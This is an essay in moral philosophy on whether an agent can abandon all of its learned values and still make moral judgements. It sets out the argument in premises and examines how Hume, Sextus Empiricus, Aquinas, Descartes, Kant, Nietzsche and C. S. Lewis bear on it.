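# Whether an agent can give up all its learned values and still make moral judgements

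## The question and the four versions of the argument

According to a long-standing argument in ethics, nobody can give up all their learned values at once and still make moral judgements. Any judgement that something ought to be done rests on values the person already has, so a person who dropped them all would have nothing left to judge by. The argument belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what could make them true or justified. Philosophers have used it against sceptics, against reformers who hoped to replace traditional morality with something more rational, and against the idea that people freely invent their own values.

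Philosophers call anyone who acts on judgements an agent. In this report, a value is something an agent treats as worth pursuing, protecting or obeying for its own sake, and uses to judge actions. A learned value is one that came from upbringing, culture or training.

Suppose Ann's parents taught her to value honesty, loyalty and kindness. In her thirties she decides that she holds these values only because of her upbringing, and that another family would have given her different ones. She resolves to drop all three at once. The next morning a friend asks her to tell his employer that he was ill on a day when he was well. Ann would once have found this hard because honesty and loyalty conflicted. What can she use to decide now that she has dropped both, along with kindness?

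Ann still knows that the friend may lose his job if she refuses, and that the employer will pay for a day nobody worked if she agrees. But she has resolved to stop treating either man's loss as something that matters, so these facts give her no reason to prefer either answer. She also still wants things, such as lunch and a quiet afternoon. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt separated this kind of wanting from caring. In his review of *The Reasons of Love*, Philip Quinn reports Frankfurt's example that he can want an ice cream for the pleasure of eating it without the ice cream being important to him. Ann could do whatever she wanted most. That would settle what she does, but it is less clear that it would be a judgement about what she ought to do. She could adopt a new rule, such as "do whatever produces the most happiness", but then she would have to explain why she picked that rule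 over any other. Or she might feel a pang when she pictures her friend's face, and base her answer on it. Whether that breaks her resolution depends on where the pang came from.

There is also a problem with Ann's reason for dropping her values, which was that they came from her upbringing. Presumably she thinks people should not run their lives on things they have taken on trust. That looks like a value too, and quite possibly one she also learned growing up.

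### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. To judge that an action ought to be done, an agent must take something to count in its favour.
2. Something counts in favour of an action, from the agent's point of view, only in the light of a value the agent holds.
3. An agent that drops every learned value at the same time holds no values at all.
4. So an agent that has dropped every learned value cannot judge that anything ought to be done. This includes the judgement that it ought to take up some new value.
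5. So an agent that goes on making moral judgements can only keep its learned values, reorder them or discard part of them.

Reordering means keeping the same values but changing which one takes priority when they conflict. Ann reorders her values if she has always put loyalty above honesty and now puts honesty first. She partially discards them if she gives up loyalty because she has come to think it makes her unkind to strangers. In both cases she can use internal criticism, which means criticising one value by appeal to others in the same system.

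The conclusion is only that Ann cannot drop all her learned values and go on making moral judgements. It may still be possible for her to drop them all and have no moral opinions for the rest of her life. C. S. Lewis made a claim about as strong as this in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), when he wrote that a person starting from entirely outside inherited value could not advance an inch towards a duty.

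The third premise is the easiest of the three to overlook. It is true only if an agent has no values except learned ones, or at least if whatever remains without them is not enough to make moral judgements.

### Is and ought

Much of the support for premise 2 comes from a paragraph by David Hume in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the section that opens the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume remarked that every moral system he had met began with ordinary statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then switched without warning to "ought" and "ought not". He asked for an explanation of how "ought" statements could follow from statements so different from them, which seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives the usual slogan for this, "No-Ought-From-Is", and leaves open exactly what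 Hume meant and whether anything like the slogan is true.

Ann's morning illustrates the gap. She cannot conclude anything about what she ought to do from "he will lose his job unless she lies" alone. She also needs a premise such as "she ought to keep him in work if she can". Learning that the law or a powerful being forbids the lie would not help. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) points out, she would still need the premise that she ought to obey.

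The gap alone does not establish premise 2. The same entry points out that non-psychological premises never entail a psychological conclusion either, and nobody infers from this that psychologists can never justify their claims. So the gap shows that Ann needs an "ought" from somewhere other than plain fact. Premise 2 also requires that the values she already holds are the only place she can get one. A philosopher who thinks that some moral principles are self-evident will deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a few candidates, among them that one ought to treat people with respect, but says they are too abstract to justify the full range of moral claims people make. That principle, for example, would not tell Ann whether to disappoint her friend or deceive his employer.

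### Four things that "cannot judge" might mean

Philosophers have meant at least four things by the phrase "cannot judge", which appears in step 4. These claims require different evidence, and a reader can accept one while rejecting another.

On the justification version, Ann can still say "I ought to refuse", and may even believe it, but she cannot justify it. If asked why, she can only cite a fact, which is not enough, or appeal to something she has given up. To refute this version, a critic would have to produce a moral judgement that an agent could justify from premises that include no value she already held.

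The choice version is about how Ann could acquire values again. Suppose she accepts that she has none and sets out to choose some. Frankfurt thought that we cannot find reasons to care about anything unless we already care about something, and Quinn adds the corollary that nothing would be important to a person who cared about nothing. According to a course page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, the problem is circular because a person needs criteria for comparing lives to justify one way of living over another, and having those criteria already means knowing how one should live. Ann could still make a radical choice, meaning a choice of basic values with no prior value to guide it, by tossing a coin between human happiness and the glory of her nation. The choice version is consistent with this and rules out only her choosing for a reason. A clear case of an agent who chose her first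 values for a reason that depended on no earlier value would refute it.

The meaning version of the argument concerns the word "ought". Ann learned it from people who were teaching her to be honest and kind, so it may lose some or all of its meaning when she gives up everything they taught her along with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Could Anything Be Right?* responds to a reader who distrusts his moral intuitions because evolution produced them. Yudkowsky replies that someone who discards everything evolution produced also discards whatever in him could recognise morality or respond to a moral argument, and he asks what "right", "should" and "better" will then mean. If this version is correct, Ann's "I ought to refuse" has no content, and there is nothing for her to justify. A speaker who held none of the values through which she learned the word, but still meant by it what everyone else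 means, would refute this version.

The motivation version also goes back to Hume. He used "reason" to mean the discovery of truth and falsehood, and he held that such discoveries never move anyone to act by themselves. Since morals do move people, he concluded that the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason. He argued that readers who examined a wilful murder would find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no vice until they looked within themselves and found disapproval. A person who found no disapproval could list every fact about the murder and still have no motive to avoid committing one. An agent with no values would refute this version if a moral judgement alone moved it to act. Some philosophers think beliefs alone can move people to act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the comparison they rely on: the belief that an experience will be painful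 is normally enough to give someone some motive to avoid it.

Even if the motivation version is true, getting from "Ann is not moved" to "Ann is not judging" requires motivation internalism, the thesis that a person sincerely makes a moral claim only if it motivates her to some degree. Its opponents point to people who are so depressed, weak-willed or evil that they see what would be good and remain unmoved. If such people exist, Ann might keep her moral judgements without being motivated by them.

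The justification and motivation versions are easy to confuse because both use the word "reason". Southwood, in *Constructivism About Reasons*, separates normative reasons, which count in favour of a response, from motivating reasons, which explain the response someone actually has. The friend's fear of dismissal may explain why he asked Ann to lie without counting in favour of her lying. An argument that Ann has no normative reasons doesn't settle what will motivate her to act.

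### What exactly Ann gives up

The argument is about wholesale abandonment, which means dropping every learned value at the same time, as she did with her three. Suppose she had instead given them up slowly. In one year she gives up loyalty, judging it by kindness and honesty. Some years later she has picked up a concern for fairness, and uses it to argue herself out of her old idea of kindness. Eventually she gives up honesty too. By sixty she holds none of the values her parents taught her, but she has always had some value to judge by. Premises 1 to 3 don't rule out this gradual replacement, since every step is a partial discarding of the sort the conclusion allows. The premises therefore don't show that people can never escape their upbringing.

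The pang that Ann felt at the thought of her friend's face raises a separate difficulty, because it may have come from her parents or from an unlearned disposition, a tendency to feel, care or respond that she had before anyone taught her anything. Hume thought moral feeling was partly learned and partly unlearned. He argued that our duties are practically infinite in number, so it is absurd to suppose that nature gave us a separate instinct for each one. Yet he also held that the moral sentiments are so rooted in the human constitution that only disease or madness could destroy them. If Hume is right, this helps the argument by showing that Ann's resolution was bound to fail, since she could not drop some of what she judges by. But it would also make premise 3 false, because she would still have her unlearned dispositions after losing every learned value. The question would then be whether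 a bare tendency to wince at suffering is enough to support a judgement that anybody ought to do anything.

Losing particular values may also differ from losing the capacity for moral judgement, which is the ability to understand, form and be guided by judgements about what ought to be done. Imagine a judge in a country whose parliament repeals every statute. She still knows how to read a law and apply it to a case, but she has no law to apply until parliament passes a new one. If Ann is like the judge, her condition is temporary, and she could take up new values from the people she meets. The comparison fails if the capacity partly consists in holding some values or other. Ann would then be more like a judge who has lost the ability to read, and who could not use new statutes if parliament passed them.

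The last distinction is between giving up one's values and having them changed by another person or an injury. Ann's difficulty about reasons arises because she is trying to justify each change by her own judgement. A captor's indoctrination or a brain injury might replace all her values without her having to justify or judge any of the steps. These cases do not affect the choice version, since Ann chose nothing. They bear more directly on the other three, because they may show what a person can still say, defend and do once the old values have gone.

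### Moral realism and anti-realism

A further dispute, between moral realists and anti-realists, affects how much of the argument a person is likely to accept. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone values, and anti-realism is the denial of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on realism defines it more broadly, requiring only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them succeed. Its companion entry, *Moral Anti-Realism*, calls that minimal realism and reserves "robust" for the view that the facts are also objective. The robust view is the one that matters for Ann.

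Anti-realists disagree about what is wrong with realism. Noncognitivists think that "stealing is wrong" does not aim at truth and works more like a cry of disapproval. Error theorists think that it aims at truth but is never true, much as an atheist thinks of "God loves you". Others accept that there are moral facts but think these facts depend on us. The anti-realism entry illustrates this with a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever anyone believes, but is worth $1,000 only because people take it to be. Constructivism usually belongs in this last group. The form that matters most here is the view that what an agent has reason to do depends on what follows from that agent's own standpoint of valuing. Southwood notes that philosophers remain unsure how to define constructivism.

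For a constructivist of this kind, premise 2 is close to a definition, since an agent who values nothing would have no reasons at all. A realist can reject that and hold that there may well be a correct answer to whether Ann should lie for her friend, one that stays correct when Ann stops valuing anything. But realism doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, facts that do not depend on our minds are the ones that all of us could be mistaken about. Ann would still need some way of finding out, and a defender of the argument will reply that every way she has depends on something she was taught to value.

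## From the Greek sceptics to Nietzsche: early answers

The Pyrrhonian sceptics of the Greek world claimed to live without any beliefs about what is good or bad. The fullest account of them comes from Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*. The sceptics trained themselves to oppose every argument with an equally strong one. A sceptic who heard a good case that wealth is worth having would look for an equally good case that it isn't, and would end up with no opinion, which was supposed to bring tranquillity.

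Scholars disagree about whether Sextus kept to suspending judgement in ethics. Machuca, in *Moderate Ethical Realism in Sextus’ Against the Ethicists?*, points out that parts of *Against the Ethicists* seem instead to deny that anything is good or bad by nature. *Tranquillity of Sceptics* argues that Sextus used this denial to counterbalance his opponents' claims and did not hold it himself. On either account, the sceptic has no belief that anything is good by nature.

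### Acting without beliefs about value

A sceptic with no opinion about whether food is good can still eat. Sextus explained in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* that the sceptic follows appearances, acting on how things strike him and leaving open whether they really are that way. *Sextus on Religion #1a* (2019), a blog post, reproduces part of the passage in R. G. Bury's translation. Sextus lists four guides in it: nature, which makes people able to sense and think; hunger and thirst, which drive them to food and drink; laws and customs, which lead them to regard piety as good in everyday life; and the arts, through which they learn their trades. He wrote that he followed all four "undogmatically", since nobody can remain wholly inactive.

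In *Against the Ethicists*, Sextus Empiricus reports a harder case from his critics, in which a tyrant orders the sceptic to do something unspeakable. The sceptic can refuse and die, or obey and escape torture. Either way, he chooses one thing and avoids another, and the critics thought that a man with no view about good and bad could not consistently do that.

Sextus accepted that the sceptic is inactive as far as philosophical theory goes, but answered that he does not live by theory and can still choose and avoid things as people with no philosophy do. If a tyrant forces him to choose between two courses, he will perhaps choose one and avoid the other because of preconceptions from his ancestral laws and customs. Sextus added that the sceptic will also suffer less than other people, since they have both the pain and the belief that pain is bad by nature.

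This reply suggests that the sceptic gave up less than Ann did, because he stopped believing that his values are correct but kept using them, while Ann resolved to stop using hers. He needs them most when the tyrant gives his order. Fear of torture pushes him towards obeying, and his senses and his trade don't push him either way. Unless pity is one of his natural feelings, only his upbringing can counter the fear. A sceptic who had also lost the values he was brought up with would probably obey.

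Sextus's "perhaps" also leaves open what the sceptic will do. He may refuse the tyrant's order if his people honour those who resist tyrants, or carry it out if they taught him to obey rulers whatever they command. He can say only that one of these upbringings strikes him as better. Marchand (2014), in *Sextus Empiricus*, treats the tyrant passage and the passage on the four guides as the two fundamental texts on the political implications of this scepticism. Both would worry anyone who hopes that people will sometimes resist their own customs.

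Tranquillity looks like a value that the sceptic never gave up. *Tranquillity of Sceptics* finds that Sextus could call it the sceptic's goal without becoming dogmatic, because of how he defines a goal. He says that the sceptics found tranquillity by accident, and compares them to the painter Apelles, who could not get the foam on a horse's mouth right, threw his sponge at the picture in frustration, and produced the effect he wanted. So they did not choose suspension of judgement because they had shown that it was the best route to peace of mind, though like Apelles they were already seeking something when they started.

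Sextus therefore concedes the justification version of the argument, because he offers no defence of his customs. Whether he refutes any other version depends on what a moral judgement is. If "piety is good" can be a moral judgement when the speaker only means that piety seems good to him, people can make moral judgements with no beliefs about value. Sextus still gives no example of someone making them without learned values.

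### What nobody can lose

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, thought that some moral knowledge does not come from upbringing. He called it the natural law in *The Summa Theologica*. Its first precept is that people should do and pursue good and avoid evil. He compared this precept to the principle that one cannot affirm and deny the same thing at the same time. Every other principle of reasoning relies on that one, and nobody can prove it from anything more basic.

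Ann can't work out from "do good" alone whether lying for her friend is good. Aquinas made this precept more specific by looking at what human beings naturally seek. Like everything else that exists, they seek to preserve themselves. Like other animals, they mate and bring up their young. Because they can reason, they also want to know the truth about God and to live in society, which means, among other things, not offending the people they live with. Aquinas derived more detailed rules from these inclinations, such as the rule that people should return goods entrusted to them. He thought this rule held in most cases, but not when the owner wants the goods back to fight against one's own country.

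In an article of the *Summa* called *Whether the law of nature can be abolished*, Aquinas answered that nothing can remove the most general moral principles from the human heart. Passion can stop somebody from applying them on a particular occasion, as when a man who knows he should not harm others loses his temper and hits someone. But the more detailed rules can be erased by corrupt customs, or by what the older English translation calls "evil persuasions" and Alfred Freddoso's version, *On the Law*, calls "bad arguments". Freddoso's wording better shows the parallel Aquinas drew between mistakenly reasoning one's way out of a moral rule and reasoning one's way to a false conclusion in a theoretical subject. As an example of corrupt custom, Aquinas cited Julius Caesar's report that the Germans had once seen nothing wrong with theft.

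If Aquinas is right, the third premise of the argument is false. Ann might lose honesty, loyalty and kindness, either through a bad argument or by moving to a place where nobody practised them. She would still know that good is to be done, and would still want to live among other people on decent terms. That might lead her to tell the truth again. Aquinas also allowed that somebody can have this knowledge without being able to use it, and compared a small child to a scholar who is asleep. So even if Ann stopped making moral judgements for a while, she might still have the knowledge she needed to make them.

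This is hard to test. Aquinas thought the rule against theft was plainly part of the natural law, but the Germans Caesar described were a whole people without it. Aquinas dealt with them by classing the rule as secondary, and he could do the same with any other rule that some society turned out to lack. Only the most general principles would remain primary, and like the principle of respect for persons, they are too abstract to settle much.

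The appeal to natural inclinations has its own problem, because people also seem naturally inclined to take revenge and favour their relatives. Aquinas said that inclinations belong to the natural law only so far as reason rules them. This lets him exclude revenge, but he then needs a standard by which reason can tell good inclinations from bad. The first precept, to pursue whatever is good, cannot be that standard because it does not specify which things are good. A defender of the argument would say that the standard comes from what Aquinas had learned to value. Aquinas would say that it is part of being rational and that no one has to learn it.

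### A temporary code

René Descartes set out to clear away his old opinions. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), he compared this to pulling down a house in order to rebuild it. The owner needs somewhere else to live during the work, so before he started, Descartes gave himself a provisional moral code of "three or four maxims".

Descartes's first maxim was to obey the laws and customs of his country, keep the religion he had learned as a child, and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions of the most sensible people around him. He would judge their opinions by what they did, because few of them said exactly what they believed and many did not know what they believed. His second maxim was to stick to a course once he had chosen it, even if his reasons were doubtful, like travellers lost in a forest who walk in one direction and at least come out somewhere. His third was to change his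 desires rather than the world, so that he would not miss things he could not have, just as he did not miss owning China or Mexico. He then considered the occupations open to him and decided to spend his life cultivating his reason.

In adopting the code, Descartes accepted that a person needs some values to act on while examining the others. He did not want to be "irresolute" in his actions while reason obliged him to suspend judgement. He first exempted the maxims and his religious beliefs, and only then felt free to get rid of the rest of his opinions, so he never tried to give up all his values.

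He also relied on values in choosing the code. He preferred moderate opinions partly because, if they turned out to be wrong, he would be nearer the truth than if he had picked the wrong extreme. He wrote that the first three maxims rested only on his plan to go on instructing himself, and that he would not have thought it right to be content with other people's opinions for a moment if he had not meant to examine them later. So he cared about the truth and believed he ought to judge for himself, and he doesn't list either value among the things to be doubted. Ann relied on values in much the same way when she objected to living by those she had taken on trust.

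Descartes could reply that all this concerns action, while the argument is about judgement. He did separate the two. Under his second maxim, he treats a doubtful opinion as certain for practical purposes, so he can follow a custom without judging it right. He also expected the rebuilding to succeed, because he believed his method would give him correct judgements. In his view, people pursue a thing only so far as their understanding represents it as good, so correct judgement is enough for right action.

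The part of the *Discourse* that sets out the code gives readers no way to check this for morality. Descartes spent the next nine years travelling and doubting, and says that by the end he had not begun to look for the principles of a more certain philosophy. The provisional code was still in force. If he had replaced it, readers could ask whether he had used any of his old values to choose the new ones, as the choice version predicts.

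### Reversing the order of motives

Unlike Sextus, Aquinas and Descartes, Kant argued in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793) that moral change can only reorder a person's values. He thought that even the most wicked person keeps the moral law but puts something else above it, rather than renouncing it as a rebel renounces a king.

For Kant, a maxim is a rule that a person adopts for her own conduct, and an incentive is something that can move her to act. He holds that an incentive moves a free person only if she has taken it up into her maxim. Everyone has at least two incentives. One is respect for the moral law, which people feel whether they like it or not and which would be enough to guide them if nothing opposed it. The other is self-love, which comes from natural needs and is innocent in itself. Since everyone adopts both, good and bad people differ only in which incentive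 they make the condition of the other. A person is bad if she obeys the moral law only so far as it suits her, instead of looking after herself only so far as the law allows.

Kant gives the example of a person who tells the truth because it saves him the anxiety of keeping his lies consistent. He may behave exactly as an honest man does for years, but presumably he would stop if lying became less trouble than telling the truth.

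Kant considered two other explanations of evil and rejected both. He argued that evil cannot come from the senses alone, because people are not responsible for having natural desires, and a creature with nothing else would be a mere animal. He also argued that it cannot come from a reason that has thrown off the moral law. A person with such a reason would be devilish and would oppose the law for the sake of opposing it, which Kant thought impossible for human beings. A free agent does not act by the laws of nature, so if it were also exempt from the moral law, it would be a cause that operated by no law, which he considered a contradiction.

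Much of the argument depends on this last step, which is open to doubt. Someone could agree that a free agent must act on some law but deny that it has to be the moral one. The step is also in tension with Kant's own evidence. To show how bad people are, he cited reports of cruelty in the north-west of America from which, he said, nobody gained the smallest benefit. That sounds rather like harm for its own sake. He would have to say that the killers were serving some inclination, such as hatred or pleasure in domination, and had put it above a law that they still recognised. That may be true, but if any act can be redescribed in this way, the examples do little to support the claim that nobody ever rejects the law.

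Kant thought that a person becomes good by reversing the order of her incentives in a single decision, which he called a revolution and likened to being born again. People can improve gradually without this change of heart, as when a drinker becomes temperate for his health or a liar becomes honest for his reputation. The revolution gives a person no new incentive, because she already respects the moral law. Kant wrote that people have "never been able to lose" this respect, and that if they could lose it, they could never get it back.

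That final remark comes close to the argument about Ann, but Kant's reason for it was different. His moral law does not come from parents or culture, so Ann could forget everything her parents taught her about honesty and still know what to do about her friend's request. Kant's own example is a witness in court, who knows that he should tell the truth without first looking for a purpose it would serve. The moral law is still a value, though an unlearned one, so Kant can accept that every moral judgement rests on a value the agent already has. But he denies that an agent who dropped all her learned values would have none left. The two things that are reordered in his account are both unlearned.

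Kant did leave teaching a role. He recommended showing the young examples of good people and letting them judge how pure the motives were. He also wrote that everyone must feel the force of duty deeply, but then narrowed this to everyone who had already "been taught the holiness" of the idea. If respect for the law appears only in people who have been taught this, an observer would find it hard to distinguish that respect from a learned value.

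Kant also ran into a problem with first choices. If someone freely adopts a bad basic maxim, her ground for adopting it must itself be a maxim, since a natural impulse would make the choice unfree. That maxim needs a ground too, and so on without end. He concluded that the ultimate ground of anyone's moral character is "inscrutable". A defender of the choice version would say that Kant could find no reason for the first choice because there cannot be one.

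### Giving up morality for moral reasons

Kant and Aquinas both thought that something in morality survives whatever else a person stops believing. Friedrich Nietzsche thought that people who relied on this were deceiving themselves. In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), he attacked the novelist George Eliot and the English moralists for holding on to Christian morality all the more firmly after they stopped believing in the Christian God.

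Nietzsche objected that Christianity is a system, so removing belief in God breaks the whole. Christianity assumes that human beings do not and cannot know what is good for them, and that only God knows. Its morality is therefore a command, and has authority only if God exists. He wrote that people who give up the belief lose their "right to Christian morality". He thought that if the English felt they knew good and evil by intuition, it was because Christianity had trained them so thoroughly that they had forgotten where the intuition came from.

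Nietzsche was writing about what people are entitled to believe. He complained that Eliot still made moral judgements, so he could hardly deny that she made them. His argument is therefore a form of the justification version. It is harsher in one respect than the argument about Ann, which allows someone to discard some values and keep others. According to Nietzsche, some beliefs support the rest, and anyone who gives up one of those loses her right to all of them.

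Eliot had at least one good reply, which is that a belief can come from Christianity and still have other support. Aquinas, though a Christian, held that everyone knows the most general moral principles. If he was right, kindness to one's neighbour could outlast belief in God. Nietzsche could answer that this "natural" knowledge is the same Christian training under another name. To show this, he would need to trace the history of each value and argue that nothing else supports it now.

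Nietzsche admitted that his own departure from morality had a moral motive. In a preface added in 1886 to *Daybreak* (1881; translated by J. M. Kennedy as *The Dawn of Day*, 1911), he wrote that he was withdrawing his trust in morality out of morality. He and readers like him still obeyed a "thou shalt". Their conscience forbade them to be dishonest, so they would not go back to beliefs they had found unworthy of belief. *For Mortal Souls*, a study of the book, describes a "passion of knowledge" that guides free spirits as they try to overcome their need for religion and the constraints of morality.

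In internal criticism, a person uses one learned value to judge the others. Someone brought up to tell the truth, for example, applies that standard to the rest of his upbringing and finds that much of it fails. He gives up a great deal, but not truthfulness, because he was using it the whole time. He could go on to question truthfulness too, but if his reason were that it rests on an illusion, he would be appealing to truthfulness again.

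Nietzsche called his larger project the revaluation of all values. Brobjer, in *Nietzsche's Revaluation of All Values*, describes it as the task of ranking values and determining what they are worth. That task requires a standard, so on this reading Nietzsche did not discard every value, although the word "all" suggests that he meant to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche’s Ethics* distinguishes the values he examined from the values he used to examine them. It takes him to have attacked moral values without opposing every system of evaluation, and to have aimed at a new system of his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche’s Moral and Political Philosophy* adds that he used the same German word for the morality he condemned and the "higher morality" he admired, and that his revaluation seems to appeal to standards that are themselves broadly moral.

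Other scholars read Nietzsche as a sceptic about value in general. Nadeem Hussain, for example, takes him to think that nothing really has value, and that his free spirits would create values while knowing them to be a kind of honest illusion. This reading makes better sense of the word "all". But it makes his attack on Christianity hard to understand, because he plainly wanted to say that Christian morality harms the people most capable of greatness, and that this is bad. If nothing really has value, a reader who does not share his taste for greatness has no reason to accept that criticism.

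Even if Hussain is right, Nietzsche does not refute the argument. A free spirit who makes up values either has a reason for choosing these ones, in which case he already values something, or has no reason, in which case he has made a radical choice. If the encyclopedias are right, Nietzsche kept some values in order to judge the others, but he had learned those too. By his own account, his honesty came from the morality he was criticising. His admiration for strength and nobility owed a good deal to the Greeks and Romans, whom he had studied and taught as a professor of classics. Their values were older than Christian ones and in conflict with them, but he still had to learn them from somebody. His finished system might have contained values he had not learned from others, but Brobjer records that he worked on the planned four volumes from at least 1884 until his mental collapse and never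 completed them.

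## 1943: C. S. Lewis's argument that all value judgements stand or fall together

Nietzsche left his new system of values unfinished, and C. S. Lewis thought that nobody could have finished it. Lewis taught English literature at Oxford, and most readers know him for his children's books and his defences of Christianity. He made his argument about value in *The Abolition of Man*, three lectures for the University of Durham. References usually date the book to 1943, although the Oxford University Press edition gives January 1944. Philosophers have mostly neglected Lewis, which the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *C. S. Lewis as a moral philosopher* (2014) attributes partly to his popularity with American evangelicals. Lewis said the book was not an indirect argument for God.

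Lewis started from a school textbook he called *The Green Book*. It discussed a tourist who called a waterfall sublime, and told its pupils that he was only talking about his own feelings. Lewis thought pupils would come to believe this about every statement of value, and would also conclude that such statements were unimportant. He held instead that some responses suit their objects and others do not. For example, he did not enjoy the company of small children, and regarded this as a fault in himself, like being tone deaf.

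Lewis used the Chinese word *Tao*, "the Way", for this belief in objective value and for the traditional morality he thought people everywhere had built on it. An appendix collects examples from Egyptian, Babylonian, Hindu, Chinese, Norse and other sources under eight headings, including duties to parents, justice, good faith and mercy. Lewis thought children have to learn the Tao, because adults must train their feelings before they are old enough to reason. But he also thought it was true whether or not anyone learned it.

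The textbook authors had values too, since they wrote to change their pupils and must have thought the change worth making. Lewis went through their book and found that they called it nonsense to tell a child to be brave, but expected pupils to believe in democratic life and thought the case for bathrooms too obvious to state. He concluded that they valued comfort and security, and were sceptical only about other people's values.

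### The Innovator

Lewis then imagined an "Innovator" who clears away honour, shame, patriotism and religious feeling, hoping to find something more solid underneath. As a test, he asked what reason the Innovator could give anyone to die for others.

The Innovator might first say that such deaths are useful to the community. Lewis replied that they are useful only to the members who survive, so the Innovator still has to explain why some people should die for the benefit of the rest. He can't appeal to honour or love, because he has already rejected them. He could argue instead that everyone will die unless somebody takes a risk. This is only sometimes true, and even then each person can ask why he should be the one to take the risk.

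The Innovator might next ask why selfishness should count as more rational than self-sacrifice. Lewis agreed that it shouldn't, because if reasoning only means drawing conclusions from observed facts, neither choice is rational or irrational. "This will preserve society" gives nobody a reason to act unless society ought to be preserved, and "this will kill you" gives nobody a reason to refuse without a desire or a duty to stay alive. The Innovator could say that reason simply sees that society ought to be preserved. But defenders of traditional morality say the same about its principles, so he would be accepting the morality he set out to replace.

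Lewis applied Hume's gap to self-interest as well as self-sacrifice, so his argument doesn't support egoism. He wrote that nobody starting from outside tradition could conclude that a man should die for his community. By the same reasoning, nobody starting there could conclude that a man should look after himself. The novelist Ayn Rand, who defended selfishness as a virtue, seems to have missed this. *Ayn Rand's marginalia on C. S. Lewis, The Abolition of Man* (1995) records her comment "You bet he couldn't!" on Lewis's claim about dying for the community.

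Instinct looks more promising, since nobody has to be argued into having it. If people have an instinct to preserve the species, the Innovator can make its preservation the goal and ignore promises and justice whenever they conflict with it. Lewis spent longer on this proposal than on the other two.

He pointed out that if people can't help obeying the instinct, books urging them to are pointless. The Innovator might say that they will be happier if they obey it, but someone about to die won't live to be satisfied by whatever good comes to posterity. So the Innovator has to say that people *ought* to obey it. But "I have an impulse to do this" is only another statement of fact. If a second instinct told them to obey the first, they would need a third to tell them to obey the second, and so on.

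Instincts also conflict, as when a soldier wants both to save his comrades and to run away. Lewis thought that each instinct pushes us to satisfy it at the expense of the others, so ranking them takes a standard that is not itself an instinct. Calling one of them "deeper" or "more basic" does not help, because this either states the fact that the instinct is stronger or more widespread, or means that it should take priority, which is a value the Innovator has brought in from somewhere else. In a passage reproduced by PBS's *The Question of God*, Lewis compares the instincts to the notes of a piano, none of which is right or wrong in itself. Even a mother must sometimes restrain her love for her own children to be fair to other people's.

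Finally, Lewis doubted that the instinct exists. He couldn't find it in himself, although he enjoyed reading about the remote future, and he didn't believe the people sitting opposite him on buses had it either. He thought parents naturally want to protect their own children and grandchildren, but that this impulse weakens with each generation, so parents guided by it would never put distant descendants above their own baby.

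This last objection is the weakest, because it rests on Lewis's impressions of himself and his fellow passengers. His argument doesn't depend on it, since even if biologists discovered an instinct to preserve the species, people could still ask whether to follow it when it conflicted with something else.

The objection about conflict matters most for Ann because it bears on the third premise, that she has no values left once she drops the learned ones. Suppose the pang she felt for her friend was an unlearned disposition. She probably also has an unlearned wish to stay out of trouble. Lewis would say that she can't use either feeling to judge which of them to follow. She could act on the stronger one, but she would only have found out which was stronger, not judged that she ought to act on it.

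Lewis's notes discuss two writers who had tried to avoid this problem. The critic I. A. Richards defined a good life as one that satisfies as many impulses as possible, and he counted an impulse as important if frustrating it would frustrate many others. Lewis compared someone who has 500 impulses, all satisfied, with someone who has 1,200, of which 700 are satisfied. It is unclear whether Richards should count only the satisfactions or subtract the frustrations from them. Lewis thought that Richards obviously preferred the richer, more troubled life but that nothing in his theory supported the preference. The biologist C. H. Waddington thought that the direction of evolution justified itself. Lewis replied that if good means whatever nature is doing, people should look at nature as a whole, which is heading for the extinction of all life, and murder and suicide would then be the only duties.

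### Two conclusions

Lewis observed that the principles the Innovator needed were already in the Tao. Confucius had called all men brothers, and Locke had written that humanity is to be preserved. Lewis drew two conclusions from this and did not distinguish them, but a reader can accept the first and reject the second.

Lewis's first conclusion is that the Tao is the only source of value judgements. Principles like "society ought to be preserved" are premises that nobody can derive from something that is not a value. People can no more invent a new value than they can imagine a new primary colour. Oxford Inklings' *Lewis on Ethics* (2006) quotes his remark in the essay "On Ethics" that we "never start from a tabula rasa", or blank slate, and that if we did, we would end with one.

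His second conclusion is that nobody may keep part of the Tao and reject the rest. The Innovator cares about posterity, but traditional morality includes duties to parents and ancestors as well as to posterity. Lewis wrote that if the duty to parents is a superstition, the duty to posterity must be one too. He gave more examples in *The Poison of Subjectivism* (1967), which he wrote at about the same time, according to The American Mind's *C. S. Lewis a Political Primer*. He argued that people who keep the duty to feed the hungry but drop the duty to keep promises get a communist ethic, while those who keep only a preference for their own kind may get a racialist one. In *C. S. Lewis*, a summary of the 1943 book, Smilde takes Lewis to mean that people must reject either all of traditional morality or none of it.

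If Lewis is right, Ann can't even discard some of her values and judge by the rest, which the argument in the opening section allowed.

### How a tradition can change

Lewis accepted some changes to morality. He conceded that the world's moral traditions, taken together, contain contradictions and some absurdities. To explain which changes he accepted, he compared two people who want to alter their native language. A language theorist might want new idioms and spellings for the convenience of business or science, and treat the language as something with no claim on him. A great poet may change it just as much, but he grew up loving it and makes his changes in its spirit. Lewis thought that only people who related to the Tao as the poet does to his language had any authority to modify it.

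Lewis allowed reformers two kinds of criticism. They may show that a precept conflicts with another one that its own defenders consider more fundamental, or that it does not express the value judgement it is supposed to express.

Ann could use the first kind if her parents had taught her never to embarrass a relative, but also that honesty comes first. If her uncle told a lie at dinner and asked her to back him up, she could refuse on her parents' own principles. She could use the second kind if they had taught her to speak slowly and loudly to old people out of respect, and she noticed that it humiliated them. Lewis did not allow her to ask "Who said so?" or "What good does it do?" and give up any value for which she found no answer. He thought no value could survive such a test, including the one that led her to apply it.

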